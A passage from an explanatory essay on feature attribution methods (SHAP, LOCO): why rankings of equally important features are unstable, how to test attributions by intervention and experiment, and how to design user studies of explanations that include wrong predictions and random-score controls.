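- Complete: it puts every pair of features in order.

A faithful ranking puts the first feature on top for one model and the second on top for the other, so it isn't stable. A stable ranking has to be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features tied. In practice, SHAP's ranking of two such features flips close to half the time. We should expect this when features are equally important, and it does no harm unless someone treats the order as meaningful. Averaging the scores over many trained models would show the tie, but the averages would no longer describe the one model that a bank or hospital uses.

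### Tests for each inference

We can test whether changing a feature changes the output by changing it and running the model again. The change should be one the user could really make, such as paying off a debt, and we should also change any other features that would change with it. Comparing the results with the scores for many inputs would also show how far the scores can be trusted when there is no time for direct tests.

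We can use LOCO to decide whether to drop a feature if we compare the accuracy of models trained with and without it on fresh data. When two features are copies of each other, each scores 0 only while the other is present, so the analyst should drop one feature at a time and repeat the test after each removal, or test the whole group together.

Testing a causal claim calls for an experiment that changes the feature in the world, preferably at random, and measures the outcome. One experiment can settle the claim for one feature. To find out whether high scores generally indicate causes, researchers would need to compute scores for many features whose effects are already known from experiments, without using those known effects in the computation.

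A study of how scores affect people's decisions should include cases where the model is wrong, to show whether the scores help people reject bad advice or only make them accept more of it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), for example, the AI system is right in 11 of 15 cases. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a loan-approval study with both correct and wrong predictions. Its six groups include one without AI, one that sees only the predictions, and one that also sees Shapley scores.

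The experiment with random highlights is a reason to add a group that sees random scores. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% with the usual 80% power takes about 1,250 independent decisions per group, and more if each person makes several. Three groups (predictions alone, real scores and random scores) would need about 3,750, roughly the number Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected for all nine of their conditions.
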